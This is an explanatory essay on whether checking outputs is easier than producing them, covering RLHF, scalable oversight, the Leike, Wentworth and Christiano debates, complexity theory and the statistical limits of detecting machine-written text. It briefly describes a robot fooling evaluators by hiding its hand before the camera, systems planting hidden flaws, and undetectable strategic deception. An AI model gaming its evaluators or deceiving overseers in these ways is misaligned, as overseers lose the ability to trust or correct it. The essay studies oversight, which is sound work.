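# What the detection of machine-written text shows about whether verifying is easier than generating

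## What does it mean that verifying is easier than generating?

In AI research, generating means producing an output that should have some property, such as being true for an answer, working for a program, or reading as though a person wrote it for an essay. Verifying, or checking, means deciding whether a given output has that property. Checking often looks easier than generating. For example, a hard sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check.

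The generation-verification gap is the extent to which a person or model can verify outputs of some kind better, or with less effort, than generate them. Many plans for supervising very capable AI systems depend on this gap. People can keep supervising systems that outperform them if they can judge work they could not have done themselves, but otherwise they are approving that work on trust.

### Training on human judgments

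Developers rely on checking when they train today's chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs and pick the better one, so nobody has to write the ideal answer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the rest of the process into two stages. First, a reward model learns to turn those preferences into a score. Further training then raises the probability of answers that score well.

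In an early demonstration, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices between pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a scoring formula for backflips by hand and got a less elegant flip. The person comparing the clips needed to know what a backflip looks like, but not which joints the robot should move.

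In the same project, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) formally assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. If that holds, users can train systems to do things the users cannot do. The paper leaves the meaning of "easier" rather open, and it could mean less labour, fewer insights, or lower computational complexity.

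The models improve while the people judging their responses stay the same. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that RLHF would not scale for this reason. It assumes that people can tell a better response from a worse one, which he said would stop being true as tasks got harder. He also worried that RLHF teaches a system to avoid the mistakes humans would find, rather than mistakes in general.

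Methods meant to get around this are called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds two conditions: the overseer has far fewer resources than the system, and cannot reproduce the reasoning under assessment. The second condition means that oversight requires verifying to be easier than generating, because an overseer who can check an answer only by working it out again cannot check one they are unable to work out.

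The usual proposal is to give the overseer an AI assistant. Suppose one model writes a large program and a second looks for bugs in it. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, points out that if the assistant names a line and an input that makes it fail, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it. People can therefore train the bug-finder with ordinary human feedback, use it to supervise the program-writer, and perhaps repeat the process one level up. This requires verifying to be easier than generating at every level. If the assistant's reports are as hard to check as the program, the person now has two systems they cannot supervise. Leike concedes that knowing when to trust the assistant is a core open problem. The approach is still mostly research, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated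 AI Research*, know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Leike's argument

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike wanted AI systems to do alignment research while people checked the results. One of his five reasons for thinking this could work was that "evaluation is easier than generation". He called this a very general principle and gave five kinds of example.

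Computers can quickly check solutions to a large class of problems called NP, but most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Spectators of sports and games can tell who is winning and who is playing well, though hardly any of them could play at that level. If they couldn't tell, nobody would watch. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. Leike claims only that promotions and firings would be close to random if employers couldn't do this, not that they do it perfectly.

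Leike's last example, academic research, is the only one with numbers. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours, or at least a few months of full-time work. Four reviewers then spend perhaps three hours each on it, or 12 hours in total. Yet committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on which papers deserve a prominent talk. Leike calls this an "incredibly high agreement rate" for so little effort.

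The figures match those from an experiment that the organisers of the 2021 conference ran and reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Two independent committees judged the same 882 papers and disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Because both committees rejected most papers, they would have agreed about 65% of the time even if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Either committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Counting near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement to 16%.

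The 94% agreement figure is misleading. One committee chose 29 papers for prominent talks and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Agreement is high only because both committees left nearly every paper off their lists. Choosing the same numbers of papers at random would also have given about 94% agreement.

Peer review does contain some signal, as Leike says, but "incredibly high" is too strong. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, since they can share a blind spot. Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and says that his examples do not prove the principle for alignment research.

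### Where the principle fails

The same essay lists exceptions, and one of his examples includes one too. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether the pills contain what is listed on the label, because checking takes expensive laboratory equipment, and the market fills with poor products.

In two more exceptions, the output is easy to make but hard to recognise. It is easier to write your signature than to judge whether a given squiggle is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

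Verifying may also not be easier when someone has built the output to mislead the checker. Leike mentions that superhuman Go programs have simple exploits, and that a malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would see nothing wrong in the training code.

Leike also leaves open the case of code that nobody may run before reviewing it. Software is easy to check largely because reviewers can run it and see what happens, but that is unsafe if the code might contain an attack. If they can't run it, he thinks rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a well-hidden flaw.

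Leike and colleagues had already named yes-or-no questions as another exception in 2018. A bare "yes" gives the checker nothing to inspect, so the checker has to answer the question themselves. The researchers argued that verifying is again easier than generating once the user also asks for an explanation.

In Leike's signature example, the checker has to work out who made the mark, and two people can make marks of the same shape. Detecting machine-written text is the same type of problem, because a detector has to infer from the words alone whether a person or a machine wrote them. Testing whether a program works, by contrast, doesn't require knowing who wrote it. Leike compares the checker's task with that of the signature's owner, who can sign easily, but a language model producing human-sounding text is in the forger's position.

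People are bad at the signature task. In *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, 100 people each looked at ten signatures and tried to separate their own from simulated ones. They scored 57.6% on average, where guessing would give about 50%, and only one person got all ten right. Training seems to help a lot. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 86 professional examiners wrongly attributed a sample to a writer in 3.1% of cases and wrongly ruled out the true writer in 1.1%. However, the examiners could give a qualified answer when unsure, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

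The difficulty also depends on what the checker has. During Leike's 2023 talk, an audience member brought up cryptographic signatures, which anyone can verify but only someone with the secret key can produce. The question is still who signed, but the mathematics makes verifying a signature easier than forging one.

### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A single accuracy score doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a checker makes. People in the signature test denied writing 241 of 550 genuine signatures and accepted 183 of 450 simulated ones. A bank would care far more about the accepted fakes, while a customer whose cheque was refused would care about the rejected genuine signatures.

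A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags as machine-written, and its false negative rate is the share of machine texts that it fails to flag. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector, 900 by students and 100 by a chatbot, and the detector flags 18 of the students' essays and 80 of the chatbot's. Its false positive rate is 18 out of 900, or 2%, and its false negative rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. It classified 962 essays correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would have classified 900 correctly. Of the 98 essays it flagged, 18 were written by students.

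A detector can miss machine-written text or wrongly flag human-written text. Its owner can usually make one error less frequent and the other more frequent by changing how readily it flags text, so either error rate means little without the other.

For facts, code and proofs, the key measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of bad outputs that the checker passes. The robot hand in front of the camera was a false acceptance. These errors do extra damage in training, because rewarding the system for a bad output makes it more likely to produce similar ones.

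### Four claims in one slogan

"Evaluation is easier than generation" can mean at least four things, and people who argue for it tend to slide between them:

1. Checking costs less than producing, in hours, money or computation.
2. A judge can be less skilled than the producer.
3. Checking is reliable in absolute terms, with errors rare enough to act on the verdict.
4. The checker's advantage lasts as producers become more capable.

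Peer review is good evidence that checking takes less work than generating. It isn't much evidence about unskilled judges, since the reviewers are mostly researchers in the same field, and it is rather poor evidence that checking is reliable. Unskilled spectators can judge who won a sports match, but they have a lot of help, such as the scoreboard at a football game. In chess, as Leike remarked in the talk, people can see who won without understanding the strategy, because the rules determine the winner. That would stay true however strong the players became. But the rules don't determine who is ahead in the middle of a game, and Leike admits in his essay that evaluating a chess position well can be difficult.

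Even the claim that verifying takes less time than generating may not hold when a machine does the writing. Leike compared the 12 hours that four reviewers spend between them with a human author's 1,000. With a machine author, the 1,000 hours may shrink to almost nothing while the 12 stay the same. This has already begun with software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the outputs exceed what experts can understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely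 look at raw code anymore".

For oversight, though, it matters most that verifying stays easier than generating as models improve. A person who can check this year's models easily and accurately is only a temporary solution if next year's models can fool them. Leike's everyday examples mostly leave this question open, because they hold the producer's ability fixed. By January 2026 he was working at Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he wrote that people could still read and understand what models produce, but that supervising models once people cannot is an unsolved problem. He added that a good part of a year's work on hard tasks without crisp answers had brought little progress.

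Some researchers now test the claim directly by having weak judges evaluate stronger models. There is a longer record from tasks where checkers have faced successive generations of models and someone knew the right answers. Detecting machine-written text is the clearest example, and fact-checking, code review and proof checking offer comparisons. Text detection is also a hard case for the principle, because Leike had already excluded questions of origin, like the signature. If detectors fell behind, that would confirm his exception without weakening the rest of his argument. Falling behind on code or facts would weaken it much more, unless there is some general reason to expect checking to be easier. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have debated whether such a reason exists.

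## Is there a general reason for checking to be easier?

The best-known general argument, which is also the one behind Leike's example about NP, comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The argument is sound, but it applies to fewer tasks than people often assume.

### A puzzle that is easier to check than to solve

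Each of four statements, A, B, C and D, is either true or false. The puzzle is to decide which are true so that every line below contains at least one correct item. ("Not C" is correct when C is false.)

1. A, B, C
2. A, B, not C
3. A, not B, D
4. A, not B, not D
5. not A, B, C
6. not A, not B, D
7. not A, not C, not D
8. not B, C, not D

Suppose someone proposes that A and C are true and B and D are false. You can check this in a few seconds, because lines 1 to 4 contain A, line 5 contains C, lines 6 and 8 contain "not B", and line 7 contains "not D". Finding the answer takes longer, because there are 16 combinations and the other 15 each fail on at least one line. You could save some work by noticing that the first four lines force A to be true, but you would still have to search the remaining eight combinations.

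This is a small case of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination satisfies a list of three-item lines like these. Each extra statement, which complexity theorists call a variable, doubles the number of combinations, while the work needed to check one combination grows only with the number of lines. With 100 variables and 400 lines, checking a combination means reading at most 1,200 items, but there are about $10^{30}$ combinations.

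Cleverer methods skip most of them. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the best method known in August 2026 took roughly $1.307^n$ steps for n variables. At a billion steps per second, that is about seven minutes for 100 variables and nearly six million years for 200. These figures are for the hardest formulas, but programs quickly solve many of the 3-SAT problems that come up in practice.

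The proposed combination is a witness, meaning extra information that makes an answer easy to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without a witness. Everything in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving the problem itself.

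Nobody knows whether NP contains anything outside P, though most complexity theorists believe that it does (P ≠ NP). *Satisfiability Algorithms for Restricted Circuit Classes* explains that the answer depends on 3-SAT, because Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that a quick method for 3-SAT would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

If P ≠ NP, then solving some problems is far harder than checking their solutions. But as John Wentworth pointed out in a 2022 post, this can't show that checking is easier in general, because NP only contains problems whose answers are easy to check. All we can conclude, he wrote, is that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy.

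Small changes to the puzzle can leave it with no known short witness. Suppose you ask how many combinations work for a large formula, and someone answers 5,312. Nobody knows of a short witness that would always confirm such a count. The same is true of the claim that no combination works, though a single working combination would disprove it.

### What changed in October 2026

Until recently, many researchers believed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables, for some fixed $c$ above zero. Roughly, adding a fixed number of variables would double the work, however clever the method. With the record method of August 2026, adding two or three variables was enough to double it.

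In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis, and both companies released machine-checked proofs. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, it is

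$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than n, so the algorithm beats $2^{cn}$ on large enough formulas, however small c is. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted a self-contained 18-page proof.

So the gap between checking a 3-SAT solution and finding one is smaller than many researchers had believed. It is still very large with known methods, since the new running time grows faster than any fixed power of n. The refutation also doesn't affect many other problems in NP. Fortnow points out that it gives no new result for Subset Sum (whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total) or the Traveling Salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), because translating these into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

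Nothing changes in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the lines in the puzzle). That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a formula.

After the refutation, people's failure to find a faster method does look like rather weak evidence that none exists. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, published a note from two years earlier about why he believed certain problems were hard. Besides his own opinion, he gave two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people had looked for a quick method for 3-SAT and failed, and such a method would make every problem in NP easy. He found the second reason more compelling. For ETH he had only the failed attempts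 and his opinion. He had believed two other conjectures on the same basis, about the problems 3SUM and APSP, and Anthropic refuted both of those too.

AI systems have also found results that point towards a gap. On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have considered it a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P versus NP itself is still open.

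For someone overseeing an AI system, though, the size of the gap matters less than whether checking is easy and reliable. It doesn't help them much if producing is hard. If someone found a quick method for solving 3-SAT, the gap would shrink, but checking a proposed solution would be exactly as easy as before.

### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth's 2022 post also gave an example in which checking is harder than producing. It is trivial to write a program that halts (eventually stops instead of running forever), such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

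Suppose such a procedure existed. You could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. It would run forever if the verdict was "halts" and stop if the verdict was "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong, so the procedure can't exist.

The example depends on the producer having many acceptable outputs to choose from. If a question has only one right answer, like a sum, checking can't be much harder than solving, because a checker who can solve it can compare the answers. But being able to write a program that halts doesn't help you determine whether somebody else's program halts.

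Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. For example, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He also thought Wentworth's example showed only that borderline cases are hard to judge. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one you get does, you can reject it.

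This seems to me to be a good answer to the halting example.

The customer is willing to reject some good programs in order to accept fewer bad ones. This works as long as some good outputs are obviously good and bad outputs at least look doubtful.

Wentworth replied that bad outputs won't look doubtful if an adversary picks them. A producer trying to mislead the customer will look for bad programs that seem fine, so the customer never thinks to send them back. Asking again may only give the producer more attempts. Suppose a producer submits 900 bad programs for every 100 good ones, and a cautious checker passes 5% of the bad ones and half of the good ones. The checker then accepts 45 bad programs and 50 good ones, so nearly half of the accepted programs are bad, however often the checker asks again.

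Christiano answered that the mathematics of halting doesn't show how common such tricks are, and that the customer only has to judge the particular program they receive. He expected that somebody could point out a trick if that program contained one. Large programs are very hard to check for security holes, because a defender has to look everywhere an attacker could have hidden one. But he expected AI systems to report particular holes for people to confirm, much like the bug-finding assistant that Leike proposed.

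Another participant objected that confirming reported flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. 3-SAT has the same asymmetry. One working combination proves that a solution exists, but no known method of proof is always short when there is no solution. An overseer with a bug-finder can check each bug it reports, but has to trust the bug-finder when it reports none.

How much this matters depends on how many misses the overseer can tolerate. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if errors carried the same penalty. He thought that a meaningful chance of catching bad work was enough for delegating to AI. That is plausible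 for work done in many small pieces, where a miss does limited damage and the problems that are caught lead to corrections. The same chance is much less reassuring if a single miss could do irreversible harm.

They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Christiano asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

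Christiano responded that difficulty comes in degrees. Researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and can settle disputes about a security hole by carrying out the attack. He is right that this makes the question testable, at least in fields where somebody eventually learns the right answer.

### Goods with hidden flaws

Wentworth also responded to the everyday examples, arguing that people's experience of delegating is a biased sample because they mostly outsource work that is easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) argued that even ordinary shopping goes wrong more often than people realise.

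He expects that if he researched any one thing in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would find some flaw that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so companies have little reason to fix them. In the comments he gave the example of a badly positioned screen. The user tilts their neck to see it without noticing, and later has a sore neck with no obvious cause. He expects that alignment research done by AI systems would have similarly unnoticed flaws.

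Christiano did not reply, and a commenter on the post said he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety since starting work for the US government. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher who defended a similar view, objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is easy, when the disputed claim was that verification is easier than generation. A refrigerator's hidden flaws would count against the disputed claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws.

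Shah is right about the logic, but his distinction helps shoppers more than overseers. Someone who could never build a refrigerator may still be better off buying a flawed one. An overseer also needs to know that any flaws they miss are tolerable, and the fact that building the system themselves would have been harder doesn't show that.

Shah said that his case for giving safety research to AI systems didn't depend much on verification being easy. He imagined people who have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and must now align systems four times as smart. If they have aligned the current systems, using them should improve the odds. If they haven't, he thought further research by humans alone was unlikely to change much. This argument supports delegating once such systems exist, but it gives the overseer no way to tell whether the current systems are aligned.

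Wentworth's evidence about household goods is thin. He described what he would expect to find, not the results of a survey, and admitted that testing the idea properly would be very costly. One commenter had the opposite impression: learning more about popular products mostly revealed merits they hadn't noticed. Another pointed out that it is easy to check that a chair is comfortable and much harder to make one that is.

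Wentworth agreed that some properties are easy to check, and said that people can usually outsource those. He worried that they typically don't include everything that matters. He argued that if people's survival depends on an AI system having even one property that nobody can check, then checking its other properties doesn't solve the problem. One possible example he gave was whether the system is strategically deceiving people.

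Wentworth claimed that most real-world problems lie outside NP, and gave the example of finding the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. One commenter replied that this isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense. Counting the solutions to a 3-SAT formula is probably outside NP too, but it's easy to describe a program that would do it given enough time. We can't write a program to choose the best refrigerator until someone provides a specification, which is an exact statement of what "best" means. Without one, we can't use results about P and NP to tell whether checking is easier.

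### What the producer can choose

Wentworth's halting example does point to an advantage for producers. As one commenter on the 2024 post said, someone generating can stay within a part of the subject they understand well, while someone verifying may have to deal with strange inputs. For example, a programmer who wants a program to halt can use only simple loops that clearly end, but a reviewer has to check whatever program is submitted.

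Checkers can get some of this control back by restricting what they accept. They can demand a witness or reject any program too complicated to follow. Christiano's own examples rely on this. He wrote that judging software is easier than writing it if the reviewer can interact with the program, get clear explanations and have the author write good tests.

Restrictions like these only help if the checker can reject everything that doesn't meet them. A lecturer can't send back every essay whose wording leaves its origin in doubt, because that could be most of them. A detector also has to allow for all the ways people write, so a machine only has to imitate one of them to pass.

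## What must a text detector decide, and how well could any detector do?

A text detector has to decide where a text came from, not whether it is any good. Chatbots and students can both write sound essays or muddled ones. Many sentences, such as "The meeting has moved to Thursday", could have been written by a person or a language model, and nothing in them shows which. This makes detection different from checking a proposed solution to a 3-SAT puzzle, because the solution contains everything a checker needs, while ordinary text contains no proof of its origin.

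### Judging origin and judging quality

Paul Christiano ran into the same difficulty, which he called the informed oversight problem, when he considered how to train an AI system to make original art. An overseer looking at a painting can judge whether it is attractive, but can't tell whether the system copied it from a picture the overseer has never seen. Two identical paintings could deserve opposite verdicts, depending on how the system made them. If the system looks up other pictures while it works, the overseer can check which ones it used. Christiano thought the problem would be much harder if the system had memorised the pictures during training.

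Once someone finds the picture that a system copied, anyone can compare it with the plagiarised painting. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed relying on a small chance of catching the system, with a penalty large enough to make up for the odds. For example, suppose an overseer compared each painting with one picture chosen at random from an archive of a million that included the original. The overseer would catch a copy about once in a million attempts, so the penalty would have to be at least a million times what the system gains by copying. The system would also have to understand the odds. Machine-written text usually has no original to find, because the model composed it afresh.

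Other oversight questions divide in the same way. An overseer can often judge from the output alone whether a program returns the right totals, or whether a summary covers the main points of a report. The output may not show whether the model copied the program, held back its best work, or recommended a product for a reason it didn't disclose. It also may not show the authorship of Leike's signature, or the strategic deception that Wentworth worried nobody could check for, since an honest system and a deceptive one could give the same answer.

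"Machine-written" is also a vague property. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes one writer who asks an AI system only to correct the grammar, another who gets an outline from it but writes every sentence, and a third who has it write a draft and then rebuilds each paragraph. Whoever trains a detector has to label each of these texts as either human or machine. The detector can then predict those labels very accurately and still not answer its user's question. A university mostly wants to know whether a student broke its rules, which may allow AI grammar correction but ban AI outlines. Schnell's own paper is hard to classify, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro wrote portions of the early drafts and he rewrote most sections. The mathematics of detection assumes that each text comes entirely from a person or entirely from a machine.

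### The best possible detector

Imagine that people and a language model only ever send four replies to an invitation, with these frequencies:

| Reply | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "See you there" | 40% | 20% |
| "Sounds good" | 30% | 30% |
| "Thanks, I'll come" | 20% | 20% |
| "I'd be delighted to attend" | 10% | 30% |

A detector given this table, and the fact that half of all replies come from the model, should pick whichever source sends the reply more often, which is "person" for the first reply and "model" for the last. The middle two replies are equally common from both sources, so the detector can only guess. It will be right 60% of the time. Better software can't improve on this, because "Sounds good" contains no further information about who sent it.

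The distance between the two columns determines the 60%. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences between them, which here is half of 20% + 0 + 0 + 20%, or 0.2. It is 0 when the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 when they never produce the same text. When both sources are equally common, as Schnell explains, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

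which is 40% in this example. An error rate of zero requires a TV of 1, so that every text a person might write is one the model could never produce.

Most detectors give a score, and the owner chooses how high it must be before the detector flags a text. A common measure for comparing them is the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

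$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

The proof uses the fact that TV is also the largest possible gap between how often the two sources produce texts of any given kind. The texts a detector flags are one such kind, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share caught against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off score. This curve can never rise above the false positive rate plus TV, or above 1, so the AUROC is at most the area under that ceiling, which is the formula's right-hand side.

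With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best detector for the four replies reaches only 0.65, because no reply is conclusive evidence of who sent it. A detector could reach 0.68 if a fifth of the model's replies were ones no person ever sends, a fifth of people's replies were ones the model never sends, and both sent the rest equally often.

With a TV of 0.9, the limit is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995, which is nearly perfect, but a detector with a false positive rate of 1% could catch at most 91% of machine texts. At a TV of 0.2, it could catch at most 21%. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that uses such as catching plagiarism need a very low false positive rate, so the two sources have to be very far apart for a detector to be much use.

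These limits don't depend on how common machine-written text is, but the chance that a flagged text is machine-written does. Schnell imagines a detector that correctly classifies 95% of human essays and 95% of machine essays. If 100 essays out of 10,000 come from a machine, it will flag about 95 of those and 495 human essays, so only 16% of the flagged essays are machine-written. If half of the essays come from a machine, the figure rises to 95%. An instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" therefore can't treat it as the chance that the student cheated without knowing what the number measures and what rate of cheating it is based on.

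One technical objection to the bound is that language models don't choose words truly at random. They use a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short starting number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. A person is extremely unlikely to write, word for word, any of the texts that the possible seeds produce, so the true TV is close to 1 and the bound rules out almost nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues accept this, but answer that no detector running in a reasonable time could exploit it without the seed. Someone with the seed, the model and the prompt could rerun the model and compare the results, so the seed would be a witness, but ordinary text doesn't come with it.

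### A perfect imitator

The limiting case, in which TV is zero, is familiar from a method of training image generators. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of generated and real images and estimates the probability that each is real. The researchers alternated between training the discriminator to tell the images apart and training the generator to make it fail. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

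For any fixed generator, the best discriminator gives an image $x$ the score

$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is how probable the image is in the real collection and $p_g(x)$ is how probable it is from the generator. An image that is twice as probable in the collection gets a score of two thirds. If the generator matches the collection exactly, the two probabilities are always equal and every image gets a score of one half. The best discriminator is then guessing, even though nothing is wrong with it.

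Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point under ideal conditions, where both networks can represent any function and the discriminator becomes optimal before each change to the generator. Real networks are limited, and a generator can also fail by producing the same few images repeatedly, which makes them easy to recognise as a batch. But a good checker can still undermine itself in this method, because the generator learns from the discriminator's output. A discriminator that detects more flaws also helps the generator remove more of them.

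Even here, quality is separate from detectability. If the generator perfectly imitated the collection of handwritten digits, nobody could tell which digits came from the collection, but anyone could still see whether a particular 7 was legible. Conversely, a model that wrote consistently better than any person would be easy to detect, provided the detector had learned what human writing is like. Writing better helps a machine escape detection only to the extent that it makes the machine's text more like human writing.

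### How small differences add up

The bound for a TV of 0.2 applies to whatever the detector receives as one text. A detector held to that bound on a single sentence may do much better on a page. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues gave this reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), arguing that detection is possible with enough text unless the human and machine sources are exactly alike.

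Suppose 60% of a model's sentences have some trait, such as a list of three items, and 40% of people's sentences do. A detector that checks one sentence for only this trait will be right 60% of the time. Given 25 sentences, it should answer "machine" if at least 13 have the trait. Each sentence with the trait multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by 1.5, and each sentence without it divides them by 1.5. If 15 sentences have the trait and 10 don't, the odds are multiplied by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. If the sentences are independent, the detector will be right about 85% of the time with 25 sentences and about 98% with 101.

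Smaller differences need much more text. Chakraborty and colleagues found that if the TV for one sample is $\delta$, the number of independent samples needed for an AUROC of $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}.$$

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the text required. If the trait appeared in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones, reaching 98% accuracy would take roughly 420 sentences. At 51% and 49%, it would take about 10,500, more than most novels contain.

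A detector also needs more text when machine text is partly human-like. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) adapts the argument to this case. If half of the material is human-like, the usable difference between machine and human text halves, and the detector needs about four times as much text.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that sentences are independent. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that sentences in one document are often correlated. Suppose the trait is British spelling, which 60% of machine essays and 40% of human essays use throughout. The second sentence then adds nothing to the first, and the detector will be right 60% of the time however long the essay is. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version for dependent sentences, in which a text consists of separate groups, such as topics, and sentences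 depend on one another only within a group. The detector then needs more text, and how much more depends on the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence. This model seems reasonable for an account that posts about many subjects, but it doesn't fit a habit that runs through everything a writer produces. Schnell says that, in general, extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but the detector's error approaches zero only under further assumptions.

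Chakraborty and colleagues also tested detection on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, using machine versions written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. An improvement supports the theory, but this one is surprisingly large. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, doubling the evidence should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. Something else may have helped, such as the same passages appearing in several pairs.

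The amount of text available to a detector depends on the task. The researchers' main example was deciding whether a Twitter account is a bot, where there may be thousands of posts. A lecturer usually has one essay, and Sadasivan and colleagues doubted that asking a student for several essays per assignment would be practical.

### Not knowing the writer

In the example with 60% and 40%, the 40% is an average over people. Suppose one student uses the trait in 60% of her sentences. This detector cannot distinguish her writing from the machine's. Its chance of wrongly flagging her rises with the length of the text, from 60% on one sentence to about 85% on 25 and about 98% on 101.

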